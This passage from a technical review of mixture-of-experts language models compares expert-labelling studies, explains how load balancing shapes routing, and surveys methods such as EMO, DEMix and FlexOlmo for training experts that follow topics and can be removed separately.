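Lasy and colleagues also used their own test to evaluate Herbst and colleagues' labelling method. On OLMoE, the method scored 0.31, although most of its labels had scored above 0.8 in the original paper. Both papers used the same model and labelling prompt, so the difference must come mainly from the test and the language models used for labelling and scoring.

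| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | From the 40 sequences with the strongest outputs | Passages with any token sent to the expert |
| Positive and negative examples | 10 and 10 | 15 and 85 |
| Score for always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| What counts as a match | A rough fit | A specific fit in context |

The mix of examples explains much of the gap. Suppose a judge using a label accepts 80 per cent of the positive examples and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of the negative ones. With ten of each, the judge accepts eight correct and two incorrect examples, for an F1 score of 0.80. With 15 positive and 85 negative examples, the same judge using the same label accepts 12 correct and 17 incorrect ones, and the score falls to 0.55.

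The choice of positive examples probably matters as much. Two million tokens contain 62,500 sequences of 32, and an average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the tokens. A label based on the 40 strongest sequences describes only a tiny fraction of those tokens. It may describe that fraction accurately and still be a poor guide to the rest. In the stricter test, 19 per cent of the labels for OLMoE were so narrow that they scored zero.

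The two papers also use labels differently. Herbst and colleagues select examples by the size of the output and show the labelling model which tokens the expert promotes, while Lasy and colleagues test whether the label predicts routing. A label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" can correctly describe an expert's effect but predict its inputs poorly, because the router also sends that expert many other kinds of token.

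The stricter test is a fairer measure of an expert as a whole, but it also favors RouterInterp. Under the test's instructions, a description may contain many unrelated alternatives, and a RouterInterp description can list them all. The labels of Herbst and colleagues are limited to 12 words, which is seldom enough to list topics as unrelated as injuries, brand names and diodes.

### Which claims are compatible

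An expert can handle unrelated topics even if each of its neurons is monosemantic. For example, it could have one neuron for bruises and another for diodes, and the router could send it text about both. Lasy and colleagues, discussing Chaudhari and colleagues' toy models, also distinguish between whether an expert represents each of its features cleanly and whether a single concept explains why the router selects it.

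Task experts and mixed experts are also compatible if an expert applies one operation to many topics. The cluster test compares feature descriptions by meaning, so closing a bracket in a physics formula and closing one in a web page could count as two topics. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs that look alike or inputs that need the same processing, but suggest that the second view may be a productive way to understand experts. This probably won't explain every mixture, since herbs and C instructions have no obvious operation in common.

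Experts that are used often and across many subjects fit either account. An expert that helps a model begin an answer would be useful in every subject, even though its function is narrow. If committees of experts do exist in ordinary text, their members would be used for many topics almost by definition.

A short label can't completely describe an expert that also does many other things. Herbst and colleagues' evidence supports labels for an expert's strongest effects, but Lasy and colleagues' results make it unlikely that such labels cover most of what the expert does. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative summaries and checking them by ablation.

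Lasy and colleagues cite some studies of that kind, which removed groups of experts. One study removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code. Another switched a model's refusals of unsafe requests on and off by disabling a small set of experts. Lasy and colleagues object, as they do with language experts, that these experts may also do other things. To find out whether the bracket-closing expert does, someone would have to remove it and test the model on much more than LaTeX.

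## Why does routing not follow human topics?

Researchers have offered three main reasons why experts so seldom match topics. A router can respond only to what the hidden state contains, the load-balancing loss discourages specialization by topic, and unrelated topics may be able to share an expert without hurting performance much. All three could be true, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

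### Similar hidden states get similar experts

A router multiplies a token's hidden state $h$ by a matrix $P$ that has one row per expert. This operation is linear, so the difference between two tokens' scores is $P(h_i - h_j)$, and tokens with nearly the same hidden state must get nearly the same scores. Wang and colleagues, who wrote *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, turn this into a bound:

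$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\Pi_r \rVert \, \lVert \Pi_r (h_i - h_j) \rVert \;+\; \lVert P(I - \Pi_r)(h_i - h_j) \rVert$$

The left side is the distance between the two lists of scores. $\Pi_r$ keeps only the $r$ strongest directions in the hidden states of a sample of text. The first term on the right is the distance between the tokens along those directions, multiplied by $\lVert P\Pi_r \rVert$, the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector in those directions. The second term covers the remaining directions and is small if the strongest ones account for nearly everything in the hidden states. Two tokens can therefore get very different scores only if their hidden states differ in ways the router responds to.

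Wang and colleagues checked this in the middle layer of five models, using every pair of tokens within each of 16 web texts. Tokens with similar hidden states consistently had similar scores, but so did some tokens with very different hidden states. For example, an expert whose row is $(1, 1)$ gives a score of 1 to both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are at right angles. Similar hidden states are therefore at most sufficient for similar expert use, not "necessary and sufficient" as the abstract claims.

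However, similar scores don't guarantee the same experts. If a layer uses the two highest-scoring experts for each token, scores of 2, 1.01 and 1 select the first and second experts, while scores of 2, 1 and 1.01 select the first and third. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest 1,200 of 2,048 directions in the hidden states. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 per cent of tokens.

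The bound alone doesn't explain why routing ignores topics, because a linear router could follow topics if hidden states were grouped that way. To some extent, this happens. When Wang and colleagues compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones, texts from different collections had less similar hidden states and used less similar experts than texts from the same collection. But a hidden state also reflects the current token, its grammatical role, the style of the text and the words likely to come next. The router responds to all of these, so explaining its choices mostly requires explaining what makes hidden states similar.

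Different language models' solutions to the same mathematics problem shared only about 60 per cent of their most-used experts. This may be because solutions with different wording have different hidden states.

Routing on a prompt predicted routing during generation poorly in gpt-oss-20b, and Wang and colleagues found something similar in Ling-mini. They gave the model pairs of prompts that asked for different concepts in the same style, the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, or solutions to competition problems in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model read the prompts. Once it began to write, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing of the prompts didn't predict which. Matched prompts probably share much of their wording, so their similar routing isn't surprising. The divergence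 is more informative because it shows that routing depends more on what the model is writing than on what someone asked for.

### Directions that every token shares

Hidden states in the same text usually share a large component. In gpt-oss-20b, this component grows in the later layers. On its own, it would favour the same experts for every token, which the load-balancing loss discourages.

Each hidden state is a sum $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the shared part and the individual parts $\xi_i$ average zero. The scores are then $P\mu + P\xi_i$, and the first term is the same for every token. This term doesn't affect routing if it raises every expert's score equally. For example, adding 5 turns scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 into 7, 6, 5.5 and 4. The order stays the same, and so do the softmax probabilities, because every exponential grows by the same factor.

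Suppose instead that it adds 0.4 to the first of four experts and nothing to the others. When scores are small, the average probability of expert $e$ is about

$$\frac{1}{E}\left(1 + s_e - \bar s\right)$$

where $E$ is the number of experts, $s_e$ is the amount that $\mu$ adds to the expert's score, and $\bar s$ is the average of these amounts. The first expert gets an average probability of 0.325 and the others get 0.225. Equal use would require 0.25 for each, so the penalty pushes the router towards a state in which $\mu$ has the same effect on every score. At that point, the router in effect ignores $\mu$ and chooses experts by the differences between tokens.

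Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified loss and small scores, and expect only a partial effect in real training, where the main objective also shapes the router. Their measurements mostly agree. In gpt-oss-20b, hidden states became more alike after layer 11 but router scores did not, and the router responded only weakly to the shared direction. Two models whose developers balanced the load without a penalty, Moonlight and Trinity Mini, showed no such suppression. The missing penalty may not explain the difference, however, because their developers also used a different optimizer. In Trinity Mini, hidden states also didn't grow more alike with depth, so there was less for the router to suppress.

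Ignoring what all text has in common should, if anything, help a router separate topics. But when all the text in a batch is about chemistry, its tokens also share the features that mark it as chemistry, and the penalty pushes the router to ignore those too. The next batch may be all poetry, in which case the penalty pushes the router to ignore the features that mark poetry.

### Two documents and 128 experts

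Suppose a layer has 128 experts and uses eight per token, and a batch contains two documents of 1,000 tokens each. The layer makes 16,000 selections, so if all experts must be used equally, each is selected 125 times. If one document is about chemistry and the other is a poem, the layer can use 64 experts for the chemistry and the other 64 for the poem. It cannot send every chemistry token to the same eight experts, because the chemistry document needs 8,000 selections and eight experts can be selected only 1,000 times in total.

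A later batch may pair the chemistry with a contract, and another may pair the contract with the poem. If a given expert gets $c$ selections from the chemistry, $p$ from the poem and $l$ from the contract, equal use in every batch requires

$$c + p = 125, \qquad c + l = 125, \qquad p + l = 125$$

The only solution is 62.5 for all three. With just three topics, perfect balance in every two-document batch forces the router to spread each topic evenly across the experts. Real training applies a penalty instead of a strict rule, so a router can depart from an even spread, but doing so increases the penalty.

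Experts that specialize in particular tokens or grammar get a steady share of every batch, because commas and the word "the" turn up in nearly every document in similar proportions. A chemistry expert would get too many tokens in a few batches and almost none in the rest.

Even when load is balanced over a large and varied batch, chemistry can have its own experts only if it makes up enough of the text. Each expert still has to handle one-sixteenth of all tokens, or 6.25 per cent. If chemistry makes up 1 per cent of the text, a group of eight chemistry experts would be 84 per cent idle. To stay balanced, those experts must also take other text, whether or not it is related to chemistry. So even balancing over large batches rules out experts dedicated to narrow topics.

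Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert covers several unrelated topics, and one of their two arguments is based on small batches. This argument explains why one topic spreads over many experts, but it doesn't determine which tokens share an expert. A router could just as well group them by grammar.

### Balancing over more text

Load balancing was meant to spread work evenly across experts, not to control what they learn. Shazeer and colleagues added their version so that experts would receive roughly equal numbers of training examples, and they started training with nearly equal loads so that the hardware wouldn't run out of memory. Hardware is also the reason the batches are small. Developers train large models on many processors at once, and common software computes the penalty separately on each processor, from a handful of sequences that often come from a single source.

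In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) changed only this step. Their processors shared how many tokens each expert had received, then computed the penalty from the combined counts. If there were too few processors to hold the whole batch, the software added up the counts over successive portions. The table compares narrow and wide balancing by perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better, and by score on MMLU.

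| Model size and training text | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 4, then 512 | 8.17, then 8.04 | 41.6, then 43.5 |
| 3.4 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 4, then 512 | 7.35, then 7.20 | 49.0, then 49.8 |
| 15 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 16, then 512 | 5.78, then 5.60 | 60.0, then 60.8 |
| 43 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 8, then 128 | 5.86, then 5.78 | 55.0, then 57.3 |

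Wide balancing helps because it covers more varied text, not because a larger sample gives a steadier estimate of each expert's load. Qiu and colleagues tested this by computing the penalty from a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, using no more tokens than narrow balancing does. Perplexity was 8.04, the same as with wide balancing. Cutting the narrow penalty to an eighth of its original weight only lowered perplexity from 8.17 to 8.16.

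The timing mattered too. In runs of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.38 with narrow balancing throughout and 7.20 with wide balancing throughout. Switching from narrow to wide after only 10,000 steps still gave 7.28. This fits evidence from OpenMoE that routers settle early, and suggests that a developer can't easily undo the effects of narrow balancing later.

Wide balancing also made expert use differ more between kinds of text. With narrow balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, whereas with wide balancing many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. If all experts were used equally, each would have a selection frequency of at most about 0.06.

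Qiu and colleagues found that general Chinese text, Chinese law and Chinese literature had many of their most frequently selected experts in common, while Chinese text and code shared hardly any. The router seems to have followed language first, since routing by subject would have separated law from literature. Differences in vocabulary could account for much of that. The evidence consists of counts of selections, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't validate the specialization more rigorously.

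Wide balancing slows training, because experts on a single processor may get uneven amounts of work at any moment. Each training step took 5.8 per cent longer for the largest model. Adding back a very weak narrow penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6 per cent, with little loss of accuracy.

### A test where the right division is known

For ordinary text, nobody knows the best way to divide tokens among experts, so it's hard to tell whether a router that doesn't follow topics has failed or has found a better division. *MoE Routing Testbed* avoids this problem by using encyclopedia articles in eight languages. Its basic model has one layer with 32 experts and uses four per token, so each language could have four experts to itself.

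To check that this division is worth finding, the researchers first compared learned routers with their ideal router, which sends tokens to their own language's experts. When the ideal router assigned every token this way, including digits and punctuation, the model predicted text worse than models with learned routers. When it assigned only the half of the tokens that most clearly belonged to one language and let the rest go to any expert, the model predicted text better than every model with a learned router.

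They then scored learned routers on two measures. Purity is the average, over experts, of the largest share of an expert's tokens that comes from a single language:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} \max_d \frac{n_{i,d}}{n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of clearly language-specific tokens that expert $i$ receives and $n_{i,d}$ is the number of those in language $d$. An expert with 70 Thai tokens and 30 Hindi ones contributes 0.7. Utilization is the sum over experts of $\min(f_i, 1/E)$, where $f_i$ is the expert's share of all tokens. It is 1 when all experts are equally busy and 0.5 when half of them share all the work.

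The researchers trained 98 versions, using four balancing methods, various penalty strengths and 1 to 64 sequences balanced together. With one sequence, a weaker penalty raised purity but lowered utilization correspondingly. With more sequences, routers could score well on both. The method made little difference by comparison. Versions that scored high on both measures also tended to make better predictions.

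The benefit disappeared when experts had limits on how many tokens they could process, like those that made OpenMoE drop tokens, because a router that sends a whole Thai document to four experts will exceed any strict limit. Under such limits, the best predictions came from strong balancing within single sequences, and each expert continued to process a mix of text. The paper notes that developers need perfect balance at every moment only for speed. Experts don't go to waste as long as each receives enough tokens over the course of training.

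This is good evidence that narrow balancing can prevent specialization that would otherwise appear. It's weaker evidence about topics, because the eight domains are equal in size and there are as many of them as experts. They also have almost entirely separate vocabularies, whereas chemistry and law in English share most of their words. If half of the tokens did best without language experts, probably far fewer than half of the tokens in English text would benefit from topic experts.

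The researchers also trained a model with 9.6 billion parameters on ordinary text. Balancing over 64 sequences instead of four again improved its predictions, more on scientific papers and mathematics than on general web pages. They attribute this to better specialization. They couldn't measure purity there, because ordinary text has no agreed division to compare with.

In a version with four mixture-of-experts layers, the first layer had low purity under every setting and the last had the highest. It is unclear why, since the language can usually be identified from the token alone, and early hidden states depend most directly on the token. A router can evidently have the information needed to sort tokens by a human category such as language and not use it.

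### Can unrelated topics share an expert cheaply?

Lasy and colleagues also extend superposition from neurons to experts, arguing that topics that seldom occur together should be able to share an expert with little interference. Suppose each of two topics is relevant to 1 per cent of tokens. If they are unrelated, both are relevant to about 0.01 per cent of tokens, so an expert that handles the two topics rarely processes them together. If they are related, so that half of the tokens that involve one also involve the other, the overlap is 0.5 per cent, or 50 times as large. On this view, an expert that handles bruises and diodes makes fewer errors than one that handles bruises and fractures.

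A linear router can easily send tokens about bruises and tokens about diodes to the same expert. If the expert's row in the router matrix is the sum of a direction for bruises and a direction for diodes, either topic gives it a high score. But bruises and fractures probably have similar hidden states, and the linear-router bound implies that tokens with similar hidden states tend to get the same experts. Whether related topics share experts therefore depends on how the hidden states are organised. Lasy and colleagues cite Elhage and colleagues' finding that toy networks tend to use orthogonal directions for features that often occur together, which would let a router separate them.

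Toy mixture-of-experts models only partly support the argument. Chaudhari and colleagues compared a dense network, which had six dimensions to store 20 possible features, with three experts of two dimensions each. The dense network represented ten features and the experts together represented eight. Any two features could interfere with each other in the dense network, but with experts, only features in the same expert could.

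The argument depends on that saving, but these models also had less superposition, which weakens the argument. If features inside an expert hardly overlap, there is little interference to avoid and less reason to keep related topics apart. Lower superposition also came with less accurate reconstruction of the inputs. The dense network did better on this than every mixture-of-experts model in the main comparison, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

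When a layer uses only one expert per input, as in many of these toy models, there is also an opposing pressure to put features that occur together in the same expert, because that expert has to handle the whole input. In a small example with two features and three experts, the most accurate of three models used one expert for the first feature alone, another for the second alone, and the third when both were present. This pressure should be weaker in a language model that uses eight experts per token, because it can divide related features among them.

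In the toy data, moreover, every feature occurs independently of the others, so the experiments can't show whether routers keep related features apart. They do show that specialization depends heavily on the starting weights. When the researchers set the initial router so that each expert received a chosen group of features, each expert ended up with clean representations of the most important features from its own group, even for groups the researchers had picked at random. If routers in language models settle as early as OpenMoE's seemed to, some of the odd combinations inside their experts may be accidents of the starting weights that persisted because changing them would not have reduced the loss much.

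Lasy and colleagues' own test on language models, described in the previous section, measured how similar an expert's topics are in meaning. But the interference argument depends on how often topics occur together. Hospitals and invoices, for example, differ in meaning but often appear in the same text. A direct test would check whether topics that share an expert appear together less often than random pairs of topics.

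### Experts with overlapping inputs

If experts divided hidden states cleanly among themselves, by topic or otherwise, each would receive vectors pointing in its own set of directions. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, tested for this in six models, including Mixtral, OLMoE and Qwen3. For each expert, they found the 128 directions along which its incoming hidden states vary most. They then divided the typical distance between two experts' sets of directions by the variation within a single expert's inputs. A clean division would give a ratio well above 1, but in 18 layers it ranged from 0.78 to 1.06.

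So the experts' inputs overlap heavily, unlike the features in the toy models. This fits experts that each cover a scattering of topics, but also experts that specialize by grammar. The overlap doesn't fully rule out topic experts, because the method first subtracts each expert's average input. If chemistry and poetry produced hidden states that had different averages but varied in the same directions, a chemistry expert and a poetry expert would look identical on this measure.

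Overlap doesn't make the router's choices arbitrary. Tian and colleagues measured how much of a token's hidden state lies outside the directions of its chosen experts. When they substituted other experts with similar workloads, that part was larger in all 18 layers, typically by 28 per cent.

They also tested whether the chosen experts complement each other. In three of the models, they ranked a token's experts by router score, held the higher-ranked ones fixed, and compared the next chosen expert with the highest-scoring expert that the router had not chosen. In all 39 comparisons, the chosen expert explained more of what the higher-ranked experts had left unexplained. Its lead grew when they replaced the higher-ranked experts with others. For example, a chosen expert might explain 10 per cent of the remainder against 7 per cent for the unchosen one, but 30 against 22 per cent after the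 replacement. The router therefore picks experts that each suit the token well, even though they largely overlap.

A linear router scores every expert against the same hidden state, regardless of which others it has selected, so a token about chemistry in a legal document won't necessarily get one expert for each subject.

Experts with similar inputs can still do different work. Tian and colleagues added a token's chosen experts one at a time and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Adding the next expert improved the predictions in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. The directions describe only what enters an expert, so they would not reveal a case like OLMoE's bracket-closing expert, which stands out mainly in its output.

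## Can experts be trained to follow topics and work on their own?

Routers trained in the usual way spread each topic over many experts, and balancing the load over more text only partly changes that. Several research groups have therefore trained models to send a topic's tokens to the same experts. Deleting every expert outside a chosen group and checking whether the rest of the model still works is a stricter test than counting where the tokens go.

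### Keeping only the relevant experts

Wang and colleagues, the team behind the language model EMO, ran this test as follows:

1. Choose a domain, such as physics, and set aside some of its questions.
2. Run the full model on them and record the average probability that each router gives each expert.
3. In every layer, keep the highest-ranked experts and delete the rest.
4. Score the smaller model on other questions from the same domain.

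The group still uses the model's attention layers, so the test shows only whether the group can work without the other experts. Wang and colleagues ran the test on MMLU, whose subjects they sorted into 17 domains; MMLU-Pro, a harder version; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Their ordinary mixture-of-experts model failed badly when most of its experts were removed. It had trained on 1 trillion tokens and had 128 experts per layer, one of them shared, with eight used per token. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered scores by about 10 points, and keeping an eighth lowered them by about 15. The full model scored 42.4 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, so a 15-point loss removes nearly all of its advantage over guessing. With only eight experts left in each layer, the model answered a question about how long two boys had slept by repeating the number 2005.

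Fine-tuning the subsets of experts on questions from their domain didn't prevent the drop. Neither did Easy-EP, a more elaborate method of choosing which experts to keep. In a study cited by Lasy and colleagues, a model kept most of its coding ability, but it had lost only half of its experts, which is a much easier test.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the cause with an article about health. In the ordinary model, the largest group of tokens from this text consists of possessives and definite articles, which the model routes much as it would in any other text. The remaining tokens fall into various other groups, so the model needs experts from all over the layer to process an article on a single subject.

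### One pool of experts per document

EMO has the same architecture and training data as the ordinary model, but in training each document may use only a limited pool of experts. Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so document boundaries can stand in for topic labels. For a document of $T$ tokens, each layer averages the router's probabilities $p_t$ over all the tokens and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

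$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

The layer then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and selects each token's experts from the pool as usual.

Suppose a layer has five routed experts, uses two per token, and has a pool size of three. The document is "The enzyme digests starch".

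| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Choice without a pool | Choice with a pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4 and 5 | 2 and 3 |
| enzyme | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| digests | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| starch | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
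| Average | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.11 | | |

Experts 1, 2 and 3 have the highest averages and form the pool, so only "The" has to change experts. Its probabilities for these three experts add up to 0.20, and dividing each by that total gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. It therefore uses experts 2 and 3, and training makes those two better at handling "the" in texts about chemistry. An ordinary model could use one expert to handle "the" for every subject, but in EMO several groups of experts may each have to learn it.

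A small pool forces a document's tokens to share nearly all their experts, while a pool of all 127 routed experts gives an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Wang and colleagues choose the pool size at random for each document, from eight to the maximum. In a shorter experiment, a model trained only with pools of 32 scored 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts but 33.6 with all 128. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0 and 38.1, respectively.

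Wang and colleagues also say the shared expert, which can do work that every pool needs, improves performance. Without fine-tuning, however, adding it raised the full model's MMLU score from 31.9 to 33.6 but made subsets of 8 to 64 experts perform slightly worse.

Balancing load over only a few documents would conflict with the pool rule, so EMO balances expert use across many documents at once, which also made its training more stable. The ordinary model appears to have been balanced across many documents too, so this kind of balancing alone doesn't make subsets of experts usable.

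#### What the subsets can do

The table shows EMO's scores without fine-tuning. The last column is for a model trained normally on 1 trillion tokens, then with the pool rule on a final 50 billion.

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MMLU, pool rule only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
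| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

EMO loses about 1 point overall when it keeps only a quarter of its experts, and about 3 when it keeps an eighth. On MMLU, the 16-expert subsets retain about five-sixths of the full model's advantage over guessing. A single example question that includes a few worked demonstrations is enough to choose a good subset.

Using pools only late in training gave worse results than using them from the start, but the subsets still lost much less performance than those of the ordinary model. Routing may therefore be easier to change late in training than the OpenMoE results suggested.

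The full EMO model is probably slightly worse than the ordinary one on most benchmarks, although Wang and colleagues say that it matches it. EMO was 0.4 points ahead on MMLU, but it was 0.8 points behind on both MMLU-Pro and a group of nine multiple-choice tests, 1.8 behind on five tests that require written answers, and 1.9 behind on GSM8K, where the ordinary model scored only 13.9. When the models were trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO was again ahead on MMLU and behind on everything else.

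### Do EMO's groups follow topics?

To see how EMO divides text, Wang and colleagues sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, labelled the clusters. The ordinary model's clusters had labels such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's included health, news reporting, and US politics and elections.

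The pool rule pushes tokens from one document towards the same experts, so it isn't surprising that they end up in the same cluster. But the rule doesn't require two health articles to use the same experts, so the fact that they do is evidence that EMO's groups follow topics. Vocabulary can't fully explain this, because nearly every token in a health article goes to the health cluster, including words like "the".

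Wang and colleagues also compared average expert use across 24 labelled domains in a sample of 20 million web documents. On a scale where 1 means identical use, most pairs of domains scored above 0.6 in the ordinary model but below 0.4 in EMO, especially in its later layers. Early layers showed little division by domain in either model.

The subset test doesn't establish specialization by itself, because every domain would also pass if the same 16 experts handled every exam question. Keeping experts at random quickly reduced scores to chance, which shows that the choice of experts matters. A better control would be to answer chemistry questions with the experts chosen for law.

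One result counts against a single all-purpose group of experts. On specific domains, EMO's subsets matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch, but they did worse than such models on the "other" category in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which contains questions that fit nowhere else. Wang and colleagues left this category out of their averages because it isn't a domain, but the result suggests that small subsets suit only narrow jobs.

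They also propose switching groups off, for example to hide gambling content from children or to restrict risky biomedical knowledge. The subset test doesn't show that this would work, because another group could hold the same knowledge.

### Domains chosen in advance

Developers can also decide in advance which expert gets which domain. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) gave each of eight sources of text, such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments, its own expert in every feed-forward layer. During training, a document's domain label determined which expert processed all its tokens, so there was no router to train.

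DEMix's advantage over ordinary dense training shrank as the models grew. With 125 million parameters per processor, DEMix had a perplexity of 18.4, compared with 20.6 for dense training. With 1.3 billion, both scored 13.8. Blending several experts' predictions for each text lowered DEMix's perplexity to 13.4, but a dense model given a domain label at the start of each text matched that.

Gururangan and colleagues report that developers can remove an expert to restrict access to its domain. However, the same attention layers were trained on all eight domains, so removing one expert can't erase everything the model learned from its domain.

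In 2024, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced Branch-Train-MiX (BTX), which starts by training separate copies of a dense model on different datasets. It then turns the copies' feed-forward layers into experts, averages the other weights, and trains the combined model on all the data. This last step trains the experts to work together but also lets each one learn from the others' data.

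*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for organizations that can't share data. Each organization starts with the same public 7-billion-parameter model and adds one expert. It trains only that expert and the expert's row in the router, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. Every new expert learns to work with the same public model, which helps the new experts work together later. The developers can then combine all the experts and router rows without further training.

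In this design, only one expert learns from a private dataset, so deleting that expert removes the data's influence completely. Deleting an expert from EMO can't guarantee this, since any expert may have learned from any document.

The full FlexOlmo model combined the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 across the benchmarks, against 42.4 for the public model. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. This is evidence that experts can be removed separately, though it comes from only one expert.

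For comparison, the FlexOlmo paper also trained dense models on one private dataset each. These models were often weak outside their own domain. The code model scored 29.5 on MMLU, far below the public model's 55.9. But some beat FlexOlmo in their own domain, scoring 67.5 against 62.2 in poetry and 53.1 against 48.5 in mathematics, so combining the experts lowered performance in some domains.

In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo, which keeps the training data separate, averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together did better with twice the computation (51.5) but worse with the same amount (46.3).

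Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) worked on both EMO and FlexOlmo. Ai2 has since extended separate training to post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's abilities. Ai2's *Train separately, merge together* describes BAR, a method meant to let developers upgrade one domain expert without affecting the others.

### Losses that reward division

Another approach is to add a term to the training loss that rewards experts for dividing the work. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, replaced the usual load-balancing loss with one based on the mutual information between tokens and experts:

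$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} H(m \mid x) - H(m)$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of tokens $x$ in a batch, $m$ is the choice of expert and $H$ is entropy. The two terms serve the same purposes as in sparse competition, with tokens and experts in place of images and blocks.

The loss doesn't refer to documents or topics, so a router that sent each kind of word to its own experts could satisfy it perfectly. Even so, expert use differed more between domains than with an ordinary balancing loss.

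Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of Python code, using another loss to concentrate the work on fewer experts. Afterwards they could delete 40 to 50 per cent of the parameters without lowering the model's scores on programming problems. But the fine-tuning may have taught the remaining experts to program, so this doesn't show that a group of programming experts existed beforehand. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, their version did no better than ordinary mixture-of-experts models and became much worse with fewer than 40 per cent of its experts.

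Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, rewarded division by domain directly. For each labelled domain $j$ in a batch, they average the router's probabilities into a single distribution, $\bar p_j$. Each pair of domains then adds a penalty of

$$-\log\left(D_{\text{JS}}(\bar p_j \,\|\, \bar p_k) + \epsilon\right)$$

$D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Herbst and colleagues also use to compute their specialization scores. With natural logarithms and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the penalty is about 18.4 when two domains use experts identically and 0.37 when they share no experts.

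Li and colleagues trained models with up to 15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text. One version used those three categories as labels, and another used 49 labels: 24 topics in each language and one for mathematics. In the largest model, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 35.6 to 36.3 with three labels and to 36.7 with 49. Half of the larger gain came from one science test, and MMLU didn't improve.

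To measure specialization, the researchers shuffled the rows of the router in one layer at a time, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. In most layers, this raised perplexity more in the models trained with the new loss, so their experts were less interchangeable. But an expert that handles commas can be as hard to replace as one that handles chemistry, so the test doesn't show that experts follow topics or could work alone. Heat maps of expert use also looked more distinct across English, Chinese and mathematics, but these differ in vocabulary as well as subject.

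Changing how the router selects experts may also encourage them to specialize by type of text. *ReMoE* (2024) describes a router that uses a ReLU function and lets the number of active experts vary. In a model with 182 million parameters and eight experts, one expert in a middle layer received over half of the tokens from scientific papers, code, and question-and-answer sites. Most experts in the ordinary version received similar shares of every source. The three sources all contain code or formulas, so the specialization could again reflect vocabulary more than subject.

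### Experts designed to be interpretable

Some designers aim for experts that are easy to interpret, whether or not they can work alone. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) introduces MoE-X, whose router prioritizes experts with more interpretable activations. The goal is to make neurons less polysemantic during training, so that researchers rely less on separate tools to untangle them later. Jungwoo Park and colleagues introduced Monet in 2025, also with the goal of making experts monosemantic.

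Wang and colleagues object that designs of this kind don't ensure that subsets of experts can work alone.

*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) measured monosemanticity in image classifiers by removing one expert at a time and recording which classes lost accuracy. Removing a perfectly monosemantic expert would destroy accuracy on one class and leave the others unchanged. With 32 experts, some handled unrelated images, such as alligators, limousines and a quilt. As the number of experts grew to 1,024, each came steadily closer to affecting only one class.

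Part of this trend may be automatic. As the number of experts grows, each expert may affect fewer images, and a smaller set of images tends to come from fewer classes even when the expert has no coherent role. The average also leaves out experts whose removal changed nothing. Language models are harder to test this way because they have no fixed list of classes to assign to their experts.

### Is a group that works alone easier to understand?

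A group of experts that can work on its own leaves researchers less to study, but it can still be large. A subset of EMO with 16 experts per layer has nearly 2 billion parameters, by a rough calculation from the model's published size. The subset test shows that a group can answer chemistry questions, but it doesn't show how the group does so.

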